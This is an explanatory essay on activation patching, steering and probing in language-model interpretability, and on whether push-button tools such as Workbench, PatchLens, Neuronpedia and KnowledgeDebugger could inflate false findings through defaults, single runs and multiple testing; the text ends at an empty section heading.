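# Will push-button interpretability tools produce a replication crisis in research on model internals?

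## Activation patching, steering, probing and what it means for a result to replicate

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a neural network, whereas other methods use only its inputs and outputs. Developers design the training process, but the network learns these computations from data, and in almost all cases the developers do not understand them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them.

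Much of that work relies on activation patching, steering and probing. Researchers used to have to write code to run these experiments. Push-button tools now run them from a menu, a form or a plain-language request, so many more people can do them and easily repeat them with slightly different settings. Whether this is a danger depends on what the experiments measure and how many decisions go into them.

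### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and a further component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. These components do not replace the vector. They add to it, so that what leaves a layer is what entered plus the layer's own contribution. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it in a form that comes down to this:

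vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, then converts the logits into probabilities.

An activation is any number or vector that the model computes between its input and its output. Patching and steering both depend on software that can record all of these activations, change one, and run the rest of the computation from there.

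### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how much the output changes. It usually takes three runs, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates with landmarks. First, the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. Second, they run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output. Third, they run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation at one chosen component with the one saved from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards "Paris", the component matters for the difference between the two prompts.

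The score for a component is a subtraction:

score = metric after patching − metric before patching

A common metric is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". In an invented example, the clean run gives a logit difference of 4 and the corrupted run gives −3, a gap of 7. Patching component A into the corrupted run raises the difference to 2.6, a gain of 5.6. Patching component B raises it to −2, a gain of 1. Researchers often divide the gain by the full gap, so that 0 means no repair and 1 means complete repair. On that scale, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.14.

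Suppose the experimenter had instead measured the probability of "Paris", and the model splits all its probability between the two cities. From the same logits, "Paris" has a probability of about 5% in the corrupted run, 12% after patching B, and 98% in the clean run. B's share of the repair falls to 0.08. An analyst who counts every component above 0.10 would include B under the original metric but not under this one.

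The swap can also run the other way, with corrupted activations going into the clean run. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, use this direction and define their score as the patched run minus the clean run, so an important component in the landmark example would get a negative score that measures the damage. The two directions can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with a thought experiment in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose an output needs both component A and component B. Restoring either one alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because the other is still corrupt, so the experimenter concludes that neither matters. Corrupting either one alone in the clean run ruins the output, so the experimenter finds both. If either component would suffice without the other, restoring finds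 both and corrupting finds neither.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components activation patching can find, because components that handle the original and corrupted prompts alike don't show up. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that track the language of the sentence. Some researchers instead corrupt the original prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its key words. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice between noise and replacement words can change which components look important.

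Researchers usually begin looking for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they credit with one behaviour, by patching many components one by one. One much-studied behaviour is the small model GPT-2 completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The researcher keeps the components whose scores pass some threshold, then corrupts everything else and checks that the behaviour survives. The threshold has no natural value. Zhang and Nanda counted an attention head as detected if its score lay two standard deviations from the average, and a stricter or looser rule would have produced a different circuit. Several incompatible circuits can also pass the same tests equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

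Circuits can also be made of parts other than heads and MLPs. Single neurons are awkward units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations using a few active "features" out of thousands or more. A person or another AI model then gives each feature a label, such as "city names", which is a hypothesis that needs testing.

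### Steering

Patching borrows an activation from another run. Steering adds a vector of the experimenter's choosing, in order to change what the model does:

new activation = activation + strength × vector

A positive strength pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. The most common way to obtain the vector comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). They took questions with two possible answers, one showing a behaviour such as sycophancy and one showing its opposite. They made two copies of each question, each ending in one of the answer letters, and subtracted the activations at one letter from those at the other. Averaging the differences over many questions cancels most of what the copies share and leaves a direction that goes with the behaviour. In their example, a user proposes eating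 only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 at a strength of 2, the model called this a great idea, while at a strength of −2 it warned about sugar and fat.

The recipe has variants that differ in ways a reader can easily miss. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced an earlier method, Activation Addition. It builds the vector from a single pair of prompts and adds it at one token position, whereas the averaging method adds its vector at every position the model generates, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes. The effect of a given strength also depends on the vector's length. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) first rescaled its vector to length 1, so a strength of 2 would be a push of length 2. With an unscaled vector of length 10 (an invented figure), the same strength would be a push of length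 20.

Steering too strongly spoils the text, so Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of strengths they used. Experimenters have to search for a setting that shows the effect and leaves the text intact. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe a search over 22 layers and 5 strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model. They picked the best setting on one set of questions and reported accuracy on another. Reporting the best of 110 runs on the same questions used to choose it will overstate the effect.

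Results also depend on the type of test. Hundia and colleagues computed a measure from the activations that, on some multiple-choice datasets, predicted which individual examples would respond to steering. On free-form answers, its predictions were inconsistent across behaviours and models. Multiple-choice tests are an obvious choice for software tools because they are quick to score, but their results may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

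### Probing

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as sentiment, from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. The researcher runs the model on each review, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe on 800 of the reviews and sets 200 aside. Training accuracy, the share of the 800 that the probe gets right, can be high merely because the probe has memorised them. The more important figure is test accuracy, the share it gets right of the 200 reviews it wasn't trained on.

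Even a good test accuracy means little on its own. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 85% of the reviews are positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" scores 85. A probe can also extract a good deal from the features of a model with random weights, so that baseline is not easy to beat either. Another check is the control task, in which the researcher assigns labels at random and retrains the probe, which can then succeed only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

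Such checks can reverse a conclusion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted a property as readable if the correct token was among the probe's top ten guesses at least 10% of the time and selectivity was at least 5%. Without the selectivity rule, one task, about the colours of objects, would have wrongly passed as readable in all six models. The researchers chose both cut-offs themselves.

Even a probe that passes every check of this kind may be reading information that plays no part in the model's output. The probe is trained separately from the model and has no access to what later layers do with the activations. It may also pick up a correlate of the property, such as exclamation marks in enthusiastic reviews. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes one for a model that controls a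 robot. A probe reads the height of a red mug from the activations, and the experimenter shifts the activations until the probe's reading is higher. If the model uses that signal, its movements should now aim at the higher position. If the movements stay the same, the model was not using the information, even though the probe could read it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a test of this sort on a probe for truthfulness in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features the probe relied on most and, separately, the features to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped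 1%. When the team derived the lists from half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones. Shared features still had the larger effect, which could not have been guessed from the probe's accuracy.

### The choices a user must make

| Choice | Activation patching | Steering | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which prompts, and how many | Pairs for building the vector, prompts for testing it | Labelled examples, and how to split them |
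| Contrast | Replacement words or noise; direction of the swap | What counts as the opposite behaviour | Majority guess, random weights or shuffled labels |
| Place | Layer, position, and head, neuron or feature | Layer and token positions | Layer and token position |
| Size | One component or several at once | Strength, and the scaling of the vector | Simple or complex classifier |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability or another measure | Multiple-choice answers or ratings of free text | Test accuracy or selectivity |
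| Threshold | Score at which a component counts | Effect that counts as success, loss of quality one will accept | Accuracy at which a property counts as readable |

A specification is one complete set of these choices. Few of the choices have a single right answer, though some answers are easier to defend than others. Someone who writes the code encounters most of them along the way, but a push-button tool fills in many of them with defaults.

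### Four ways for a finding to fail

Suppose a researcher reports that component A in one model supplies the city when the model completes sentences about landmarks. A colleague can check this claim in several ways, and it can pass some checks and fail others.

The colleague might run the same code on the same prompts with the same settings. If the score differs, the finding is not reproducible. Or the colleague might keep the prompts but switch one setting to another defensible choice, such as measuring probability instead of logit difference. If A then drops below the threshold, the finding is not robust. The colleague might also test the same claim on new landmarks. If the finding disappears, it is not replicable. Finally, the colleague might look for an equivalent component in another model, or try sentences about people and their birthplaces. A finding that holds only where the researcher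 first saw it does not generalise.

Writers use these words inconsistently. The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, says that in 2013 a large computing association adopted definitions that swapped "reproducible" and "replicable". The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that some of the organisation's own "reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. The organisation's current definitions of reproducibility, robustness and replicability match the ones above. Machine-learning researchers have used a similar scheme since at least *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), although there "generalisable" means that a conclusion holds when both the data and the analytical tools change. For claims about a model's internals, the generalisation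 that usually matters is to another model or task. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model on one task may not transfer to another.

The Center for Open Science stresses that passing one check does not imply passing the next. With language models, the gap can be wide. A trained model's weights stay fixed, so software that saves every setting can return the same score each time it is rerun. The finding is then easy to reproduce, but it may still depend on one metric or on forty prompts that happened to favor it. Méloux and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate variation due to prompt sampling from variation due to the analyst's method.

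The type of failure also depends on how much the researcher claimed. Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts the experimenter used. If a result found on prompts about landmarks does not hold for birthplaces, that counts against the claim that component A "stores geographical facts", but not against a claim about landmarks alone.

### What would count as a replication crisis

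Single failures to replicate are ordinary in science. FORRT's glossary entry *Reproducibility crisis* reserves the term for the finding that a large proportion of published studies do not replicate, and attributes this to poor research and publication practices. Bird (2021), in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, notes that people use the phrase for both the high rate of failure and the sense of crisis that follows. He cites the biotechnology company Amgen, whose scientists tried to repeat 53 studies in cancer research and related fields and succeeded with six. Bird disputes the usual explanation, arguing that when most of the hypotheses scientists test are false, even careful work yields many false positives, and that the failures surprise people because they have forgotten this.

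We can define a replication crisis without settling that dispute. A field has one if a large share of its accepted findings fail when checked and researchers had not expected them to. There is no agreed threshold for a "large" share. The definition covers only accepted findings because even a thousand careless runs in a web interface do no harm if nobody publishes, cites or builds on them. A high failure rate among patching scores from default settings is a crisis if researchers had treated those scores as knowledge, but an expected part of exploration if they had treated them as hints to follow up. A failure to generalise counts only if the original claim was general.

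Push-button tools will increase the number of experiments. They also make it easier to repeat someone else's experiment with different settings. Will they lead the field to accept unsound findings faster than researchers can detect them?

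## What no-code interpretability tools decide for their users

Whether no-code interpretability tools produce a replication crisis depends heavily on their default settings and on what they display beside a result. By late 2026, several tools let people experiment on a model's internals without programming, and they differ widely in which decisions they leave to the user.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open-weight models on shared servers so that researchers elsewhere can experiment on them. It opened its no-code interface, Workbench, for public beta testing in October 2025 (NDIF, 2025). Gabriele Sarti (2026), who works on the project, said in a talk that Workbench at first offered only the logit lens, which converts an activation from an intermediate layer into next-token scores, as though the model had to answer at that point. He had since used Workbench to patch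 activations in a 405-billion-parameter Llama model by drag and drop. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes another drag-and-drop interface to NDIF's models, this one for people with no background in machine learning.

Johnny Lin's open-source site Neuronpedia lets users search 50 million features and vectors and steer models with them. When Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) compared interpretability software in August 2026 for *MURANO*, they found documentation on Neuronpedia for steering, sparse autoencoders and probing, but none for activation patching. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for knowledge editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it gives a different answer about one fact. The San Francisco company Goodfire sells Silico, in which an AI agent does much of the work.

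The makers' own pages and papers document the following:

| Tool | What the user chooses | What the tool fixes or presets | Prompts per run | Comparison shown | Saving a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workbench | Model, prompt, where to patch | Not documented | One at a time in NDIF's teaching exercises | Not documented | Not documented |
| PatchLens | Model, two prompts, layer, token positions | One activation per patch, same layer in both runs | One pair | Unpatched run | History of earlier prompts |
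| Neuronpedia steering | Model, feature or vector, strength, seed, temperature, method | Simple addition, unless the user changes it | One chat; more through code | Unsteered reply | Share link |
| KnowledgeDebugger | Fact, editing method, layer, metrics | Layer 17 for the main method on GPT2-XL | One prompt, with one or more edits | Unedited model | File with all settings and the outcome |
| Silico | Not documented | An agent plans the experiments | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

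### One run at a time

PatchLens turns each prompt into a grid with a row for every token and a column for every layer. Each cell shows the word the logit lens gives for that token and layer. In the main example, the user enters one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and a matching one about the Colosseum, then drags the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 onto the last piece of "Colosseum" at the same layer. A third grid then shows the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

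The largest model on the menu has 126 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 1,260 cells where an activation could be inserted, and the user has now tried one. Lincroft and colleagues deliberately limit each patch to a single cell, and turned down a request from pilot users to allow several, because they thought it would make the idea harder to grasp. They acknowledge that one successful patch does not establish that the information sits only in that cell, or that the same cell matters for another pair of prompts. Researchers answer those questions with a sweep across layers, positions and prompts, which PatchLens does not offer.

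Sarti makes a similar distinction for Workbench. For a quick patching experiment, he would rather use Workbench than write code, changing the prompt and trying again, but he expects researchers to use NDIF's programming libraries for evaluations over whole datasets. Neuronpedia's steering page handles one chat at a time, while its programming interface accepts 240 steering requests an hour. At that rate, testing the 110 combinations of layer and strength that Hundia and colleagues searched would take less than half an hour for one prompt.

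No-code tools let users run an experiment once without programming, but repeating it a hundred times usually requires code. Someone who can't program can keep changing a prompt by hand until something interesting happens. It is much harder for them to find out how *often* it happens, which they need to know to make a replicable claim.

### Settings that are easy to miss

Neuronpedia exposes more settings than the other tools, which creates a different problem, because the same strength can have different effects depending on the steering method. According to its user guide, *Steering*, the default method adds strength × vector to the activations. A second method multiplies the part of the activation that lies along the vector by the strength and leaves the rest unchanged. A third caps the activation in that direction at the strength. A strength of 0 therefore changes nothing under the default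 method, but under the second it removes the part along the vector.

A separate multiplier also applies to every strength. The guide's sample request sets a feature's strength to 38.5 and the multiplier to 4, for a total of 154. Anyone who copied the 38.5 but left the multiplier at 1 would steer the model with a quarter of that strength. Steering strength can determine whether the output is readable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues steered a small Gemma model with a "California" feature, a strength of 420 left broken or repeated word fragments in two of the replies they displayed. At 2,000, all four replies became repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

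Some decisions come before the experiment itself. Neuronpedia can search for the features that respond to a user's text, and by default it ranks them by their highest activation on any single token. A feature that is moderately active throughout the sentence will rank lower unless the user changes the sorting. In PatchLens, a stray space at the end of a prompt used to produce misleading output, which led two pilot users to lose confidence in the tool. The software now cleans up the spacing before it runs the model. This is a sensible fix, but the model may receive slightly different text from what the user typed.

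PatchLens's guided lessons use only prompts that someone has already checked for an interpretable result. Lincroft and colleagues have a good reason for this, because a beginner can't tell a patch that truly has no effect from a badly written prompt or a broken tool. But a learner who has seen only prompts chosen because they work doesn't know how often patching fails.

People who write code inherit defaults too. KnowledgeDebugger takes its preset layer from EasyEdit, a programming library, so a programmer who accepted the library's setting would edit the same layer. One patching method in Murano, the code library that Bayat Makou and colleagues built, traces an effect from one component to another. By default, it lets MLPs between the two carry part of the effect, so the score measures more than the direct connection. Murano's probing function has a safer default, cross-validation, which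 repeatedly trains the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. A beginner who accepts that setting gets a better experiment than one who reports training accuracy.

### Comparisons and records

Neuronpedia shows the steered reply next to the unmodified model's reply. This makes the effect easy to see, but the unmodified reply is not a null baseline, because many vectors would change the reply if applied strongly enough. The user also needs to know what a random vector of the same length does. Signed-in users can run this check by entering their own vectors, but they have to think of it themselves.

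The tools also leave users to account for chance variation. Unless the temperature is zero, the model picks its words partly at random. Reusing a seed reproduces the same output but doesn't show whether another seed would produce the same behaviour. PatchLens shades its cells by how probable a token is at a given layer for a single prompt. A newcomer could mistake this for a measure of certainty about the finding, but it doesn't show how the result would vary across other prompts. The published descriptions of Workbench, PatchLens, Neuronpedia's steering page and KnowledgeDebugger mention neither error bars on an experiment's result nor an automatic null baseline.

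KnowledgeDebugger keeps the best record of a run. It exports every parameter and the outcome in a file that another person can load to repeat the run. Neuronpedia offers a link to a saved chat. It also produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. The record for these graphs may be less complete, because Neuronpedia's file format makes the settings that generated them optional. NDIF doesn't mention an export in its descriptions of Workbench, and the instructions in David Bau's copy of the code cover only installation. In March 2026 Sarti was working on a library that returns patching results in an easily saved form, which he said would make it easier to work with Workbench.

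Even a perfect export describes only the run that the user chose to export. Neuronpedia stores searches and steering runs so that pages reload quickly, but nobody else can browse them unless the user shares a link. This is a reasonable privacy rule, but it means that a reader who opens a link to a striking reply can't see how many attempts the user made before getting it.

### KnowledgeDebugger's three case studies

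Benz and colleagues divide research on model knowledge into two phases. Researchers first explore individual samples, and if the results look promising, they run more statistically robust experiments. KnowledgeDebugger is for the first phase. The paper's three case studies, all on the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT2-XL, show how useful such exploration can be and how easily researchers can draw conclusions that it doesn't support.

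The first case concerns ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer. Benz and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", which it completed with "South Africa". In the logit lens, a related word, "Cape", first appeared among the top ten predictions at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42. After they used ROME to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" reached first place at layer 24. They conclude that the model processes an injected fact differently from one it learned in training.

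Benz and colleagues made this edit at layer 17, EasyEdit's default. KnowledgeDebugger can also run a causal trace, a form of activation patching used to find the layer most responsible for an answer, and here the trace identified layer 7. They report in a footnote that editing layer 7 gave qualitatively similar results. This was the right robustness check, although they don't say at which layer "Germany" then reached first place. They also count a gap of 15 layers between the first appearance of "Cape" in the top ten and the arrival of "Germany" in first place. The gap would be 18 layers if they used first place for both answers. Their choice works against their own conclusion, but it shows how many small decisions go into a single example. A null baseline, in which ROME writes "South Africa" back in, would also have helped by separating the effect of editing from any difference between the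 two answers.

The second case tests a published explanation for why a single ROME edit sometimes wrecks a model. ROME calculates its change to the layer's weights W as follows:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here k is the vector that represents the subject at that layer, v is the output that would produce the new answer, and C summarises the vectors that ordinary text produces there. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v, so the edit does what the user asked. But if the denominator is close to zero, the change becomes very large and damages far more than one fact. Earlier researchers had observed this when the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt.

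Benz and colleagues tried three new edits. Editing "Sri Lanka", which was at the start of the prompt but had more than one token, did not break the model, and neither did editing "Germany", a single token in the middle. When they edited "China", a single token at the start, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold, and the denominator and the size of the change left their normal ranges by three orders of magnitude. They conclude from these edits that the published results "generalize to unseen cases".

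Three edits are too few to support that claim. Suppose that only half of the edits the rule flags cause a collapse, and that a fifth of those it doesn't flag do too. Three trials would still match the rule about a third of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32). Benz and colleagues also have other evidence. The abnormal denominator appeared exactly where the explanation predicts, and a corrected version of ROME brought all the measurements back to normal. This is good evidence about the cause of the "China" collapse, but little evidence about how often the rule holds. The edits also used only one model, so they replicate the result on a small scale without showing that it generalises.

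In the third case the same tool exposes a weakness in a popular method. Benz and colleagues ran causal traces on different wordings of one fact, using only prompts that the model completed correctly:

| Wording | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

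When the prompt was reworded, the layer that causal tracing identified for a fact about Seattle's Space Needle moved between 14 and 18. A user who traced only one wording would have received a single precise layer number, with no sign that it was unstable. Finding the instability took a few more prompts and little effort, which is a point in favour of easy tools. Benz and colleagues cautiously write that the traces tended to land in the same region of the model, that the variation needs deeper study, and that causal tracing "may not be suitable" for picking out one layer. In the heading above this passage, they more bluntly call the method a poor predictor of where knowledge is located.

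### Where tool makers draw the line

Most of these makers agree with Benz and colleagues that a no-code tool is a starting point. *NDIF* (2026), a conference poster, presents Workbench as a platform for rapid exploration and teaching. When Anthropic released its software for attribution graphs, it directed newcomers to the Neuronpedia interface and people planning more sophisticated research to the code. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* is less restrictive, describing a platform for interpretability research with free tools "to test ideas".

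A pattern found while exploring has to be tested against other explanations before it can be confirmed. In *Week 1* of a course at Northeastern University, which hosts NDIF, students use Workbench to repeat the known observation that the logit lens shows English words in the middle layers of some models as they translate from French to Chinese. The model may be using English as an internal common language. The course also offers two more mundane explanations, that the step which turns activations into words favours English, or that the pattern comes from how the software cuts text into tokens. The heatmap alone can't show which explanation is right, so students must design experiments that would tell them apart.

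That work happens outside the interface. Lincroft and colleagues observe that experts automatically take the limits of a patching result into account, but the on-screen output does not show those limits, so they place written explanations next to each view. Users can still go beyond exploration. Benz and colleagues said in their opening lines that their tool was for exploration, yet they drew a general conclusion from three edits.

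### When an agent designs the experiment

With Silico, the user may not choose the individual experiments. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an agent that plans and runs experiments, returns results and learns over time. *MIT Technology Review* reported on the launch on 30 April 2026, according to a summary by AInauten, and customers must request access. Goodfire promises to reveal whether a prediction rests on real understanding or on spurious correlations, but its page does not explain how the agent chooses its prompts and baselines, whether it reports failed attempts, or what a customer can export.

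Goodfire bases its case on results. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* promises to take AI training "from alchemy to precision engineering". It reports cutting a language model's hallucinations by 58% without lowering its scores on standard benchmarks, and using probes to end a model's reasoning early, which saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. These results are easier to check than a claim about what a feature means, because anyone with the model can count errors before and after the change.

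The interpretability researcher Leonard Bereska has criticised Silico's engineering claims. The published results also don't show that a customer's agent will do equally well on an unfamiliar model, because Goodfire presents them as the work of its own researchers, who know the methods well. Nor does a drop in errors prove that the explanation behind the change was correct, since an intervention can work for reasons its designer didn't have in mind. Goodfire acknowledges in *You and Your Research Agent* that agents still fall short in parts of interpretability research.

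Coding agents are also starting to use the open tools. Sarti described instruction files that let agents such as Claude Code run patching experiments through NDIF's library. When a listener asked why anyone should still build simpler interfaces, he cited teaching, quick prototypes and the value of a shared format. An agent that can write the code removes the practical limit of one run at a time. It could try all 1,260 patches for a ten-token prompt, then report either the whole grid or only the patch that changed "Rome" to "Paris". A reader who sees only that patch needs to know how many others the agent tried.

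## How many cheap analyses produce false findings

Every extra attempt is another chance to get a striking result by luck. Suppose a researcher patches a model at 12 layers and 10 token positions, and tests at each of the 120 places whether patching there changes the answer across a sample of prompts. With the conventional 5% threshold, a test reports an effect 5% of the time when there isn't one. If none of the 120 places matters, the researcher should expect 120 × 0.05 = 6 false hits. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

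1 − 0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 99.8%

In 2009, researchers demonstrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that a standard analysis, without correction for the number of tests, found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs.

In a transformer, the 120 tests would not be independent. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so activations at layer 8 resemble those at layer 9, and patching either gives similar results. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, points out that the expected number of false hits is easy to work out, but that dependence between tests greatly affects how much the number varies. In the extreme case where all 12 layers at a given position always give the same result, there are effectively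 only ten tests, and the chance of any false hit falls to 40%. The average is still six, because false hits come in groups of 12. Researchers are more likely to mistake such a group for a discovery than a single stray hit, because it runs through every layer at the same word.

The simplest standard correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 120, or about 0.0004. Benjamini and Hochberg's less strict method limits the expected share of false hits among those a researcher reports. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) notes that many methods of this second type still work under some forms of dependence between tests, although the share of false hits in any one study can vary widely around the average. Researchers need to know how many tests they ran to use any of these methods, and they may not know after an afternoon of dragging cells around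 a grid.

Patching results usually come as scores rather than p-values, which give the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect. If patching changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" on a single pair of prompts, that result has no sampling error. Chance matters once the researcher claims that the patched component handles landmarks in general, because the prompts they tried are then only a sample. A threshold on the scores doesn't avoid the problem. If the scores of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small followed a bell curve, Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations from the average would pick out six or seven heads whether or not any of them mattered.

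### Small choices add up

A researcher can also test the same hypothesis in several ways. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured what this does to the false-positive rate. They simulated 15,000 experiments for each of several scenarios, starting from two groups of 20 observations. All the observations came from the same distribution, so any significant difference was false. They then counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant:

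| What the researcher may vary | False-positive rate | A comparable choice in patching |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | One specification, fixed in advance |
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Logit difference, probability or a combination |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Write more prompts after a weak result |
| Adjust for gender, or look for a different effect in men and women | 11.7% | Adjust for prompt length, or look for a different effect in long prompts |
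| Leave out one of three conditions | 12.6% | Leave out one of three kinds of corrupted prompt |

Each choice alone raises the false-positive rate only modestly. Combining the first two raises it to 14.4%, adding the gender analyses raises it to 30.9%, and allowing all four raises it to 60.7%. With all four allowed, the rate is still 21.5% under a stricter 1% significance threshold.

The figures for patching will differ, partly because some of its choices overlap more. Three independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 14.3%, but the three analyses of two outcome measures gave only 9.5% because the measures were correlated. Logit difference and probability come from the same logits, so switching between them may add less than switching between two psychological questionnaires. But Simmons and colleagues left out many common choices. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) later compiled and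 simulated 12 such strategies in *Big little lies*.

Simmons and colleagues also showed how convincing a false finding can look. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then asked for their birth dates. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.04. A song cannot change anyone's age, so the apparent effect was false even though the data were real and the statistical method was legitimate.

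In another of their simulations, a researcher starts with 10 observations per group, tests again after adding each further observation to each group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This gives a false-positive rate of 22%. Someone using a one-prompt-at-a-time interface who keeps typing prompts until the pattern looks clear is doing much the same thing.

### One analysis can be enough

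The researcher in these simulations tries several analyses and reports one that worked. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that someone who runs only one analysis can have the same problem when they would have run a different one if the data had been different.

Suppose a user suspects that a component carries city names. They look at some outputs for landmarks and for birthplaces, decide that the landmarks seem more promising, and test only those. They would have tested the birthplaces instead if those had looked better. If neither effect exists and the two sets of data are independent, the user's false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, even though they ran only one test at the 5% level.

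Gelman and Loken express this difference in notation, with y for the data and φ for the analytic choices. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes T(y; φ), while one whose choices depend on the data computes T(y; φ(y)). Both report a single result T, so the two can look identical in a published paper. But a p-value describes what would happen over many possible datasets, so it is correct only if it accounts for the analysis the researcher would have run on each one.

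They came to regret the words "fishing" and "p-hacking" because these suggest deliberate searching, so researchers who know they did not search conclude that they are safe. The point applies to PatchLens, whose users see a grid of the model's intermediate predictions before they decide which cell to patch. This is a sensible way to explore, but the data have already influenced the choice of experiment.

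Gelman and Loken were writing about small effects in noisy data, and they say multiplicity would not be a big problem with large effects, large samples and little noise. Patching experiments can meet all three conditions. If restoring one component closes 80% of the gap between two answers on hundreds of varied prompts, chance is an unlikely explanation. Forking paths are a greater danger for components that barely pass the threshold. Those components can determine how large a circuit appears and which layers it seems to occupy.

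### What share of the findings are true

A false-positive rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of positive findings are false. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* keeps the two quantities apart by calling the second one the false positive risk. It depends on how many of the hypotheses were true in the first place (the prior) and on the chance that a study detects a true effect (its power):

share of positive findings that are true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

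Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. They detect 80 of the true effects but also report effects for 45 of the 900 false hypotheses, so 80 of their 125 positive findings, or 64%, are true. If the false-positive rate is instead 30%, about what Simmons and colleagues found for three of their choices combined, the number of false findings rises to 270 and the share of positive findings that are true falls to 23%.

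Easy tools could also affect the prior. A researcher who has to spend a day writing code will probably choose a hypothesis they have some reason to believe, whereas someone with a menu can try anything. Bird's base-rate argument applies here: if only 1% of the hypotheses are true, then 14% of the positive findings will be true, even with a false-positive rate of 5%. By the same formula, if researchers use a tool to check well-supported claims with a prior of 50%, 73% of their positive findings will be true, even with a false-positive rate of 30%.

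*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that flexible analysis also finds more of the true effects. In its illustration, p-hacking raises the false-positive rate to 10% but might also raise power from 20% to 40%. With a prior of 10%, 31% of positive findings are true both before and after. The gain in power can therefore offset the extra false positives in weak studies, but it helps much less when power is already high, because power cannot exceed 100%. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, perfect power would raise the share of positive findings that are true only from 23% to 27%. Interpretability researchers can usually get high power by adding prompts, so they would benefit little from this effect.

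### When another run costs almost nothing

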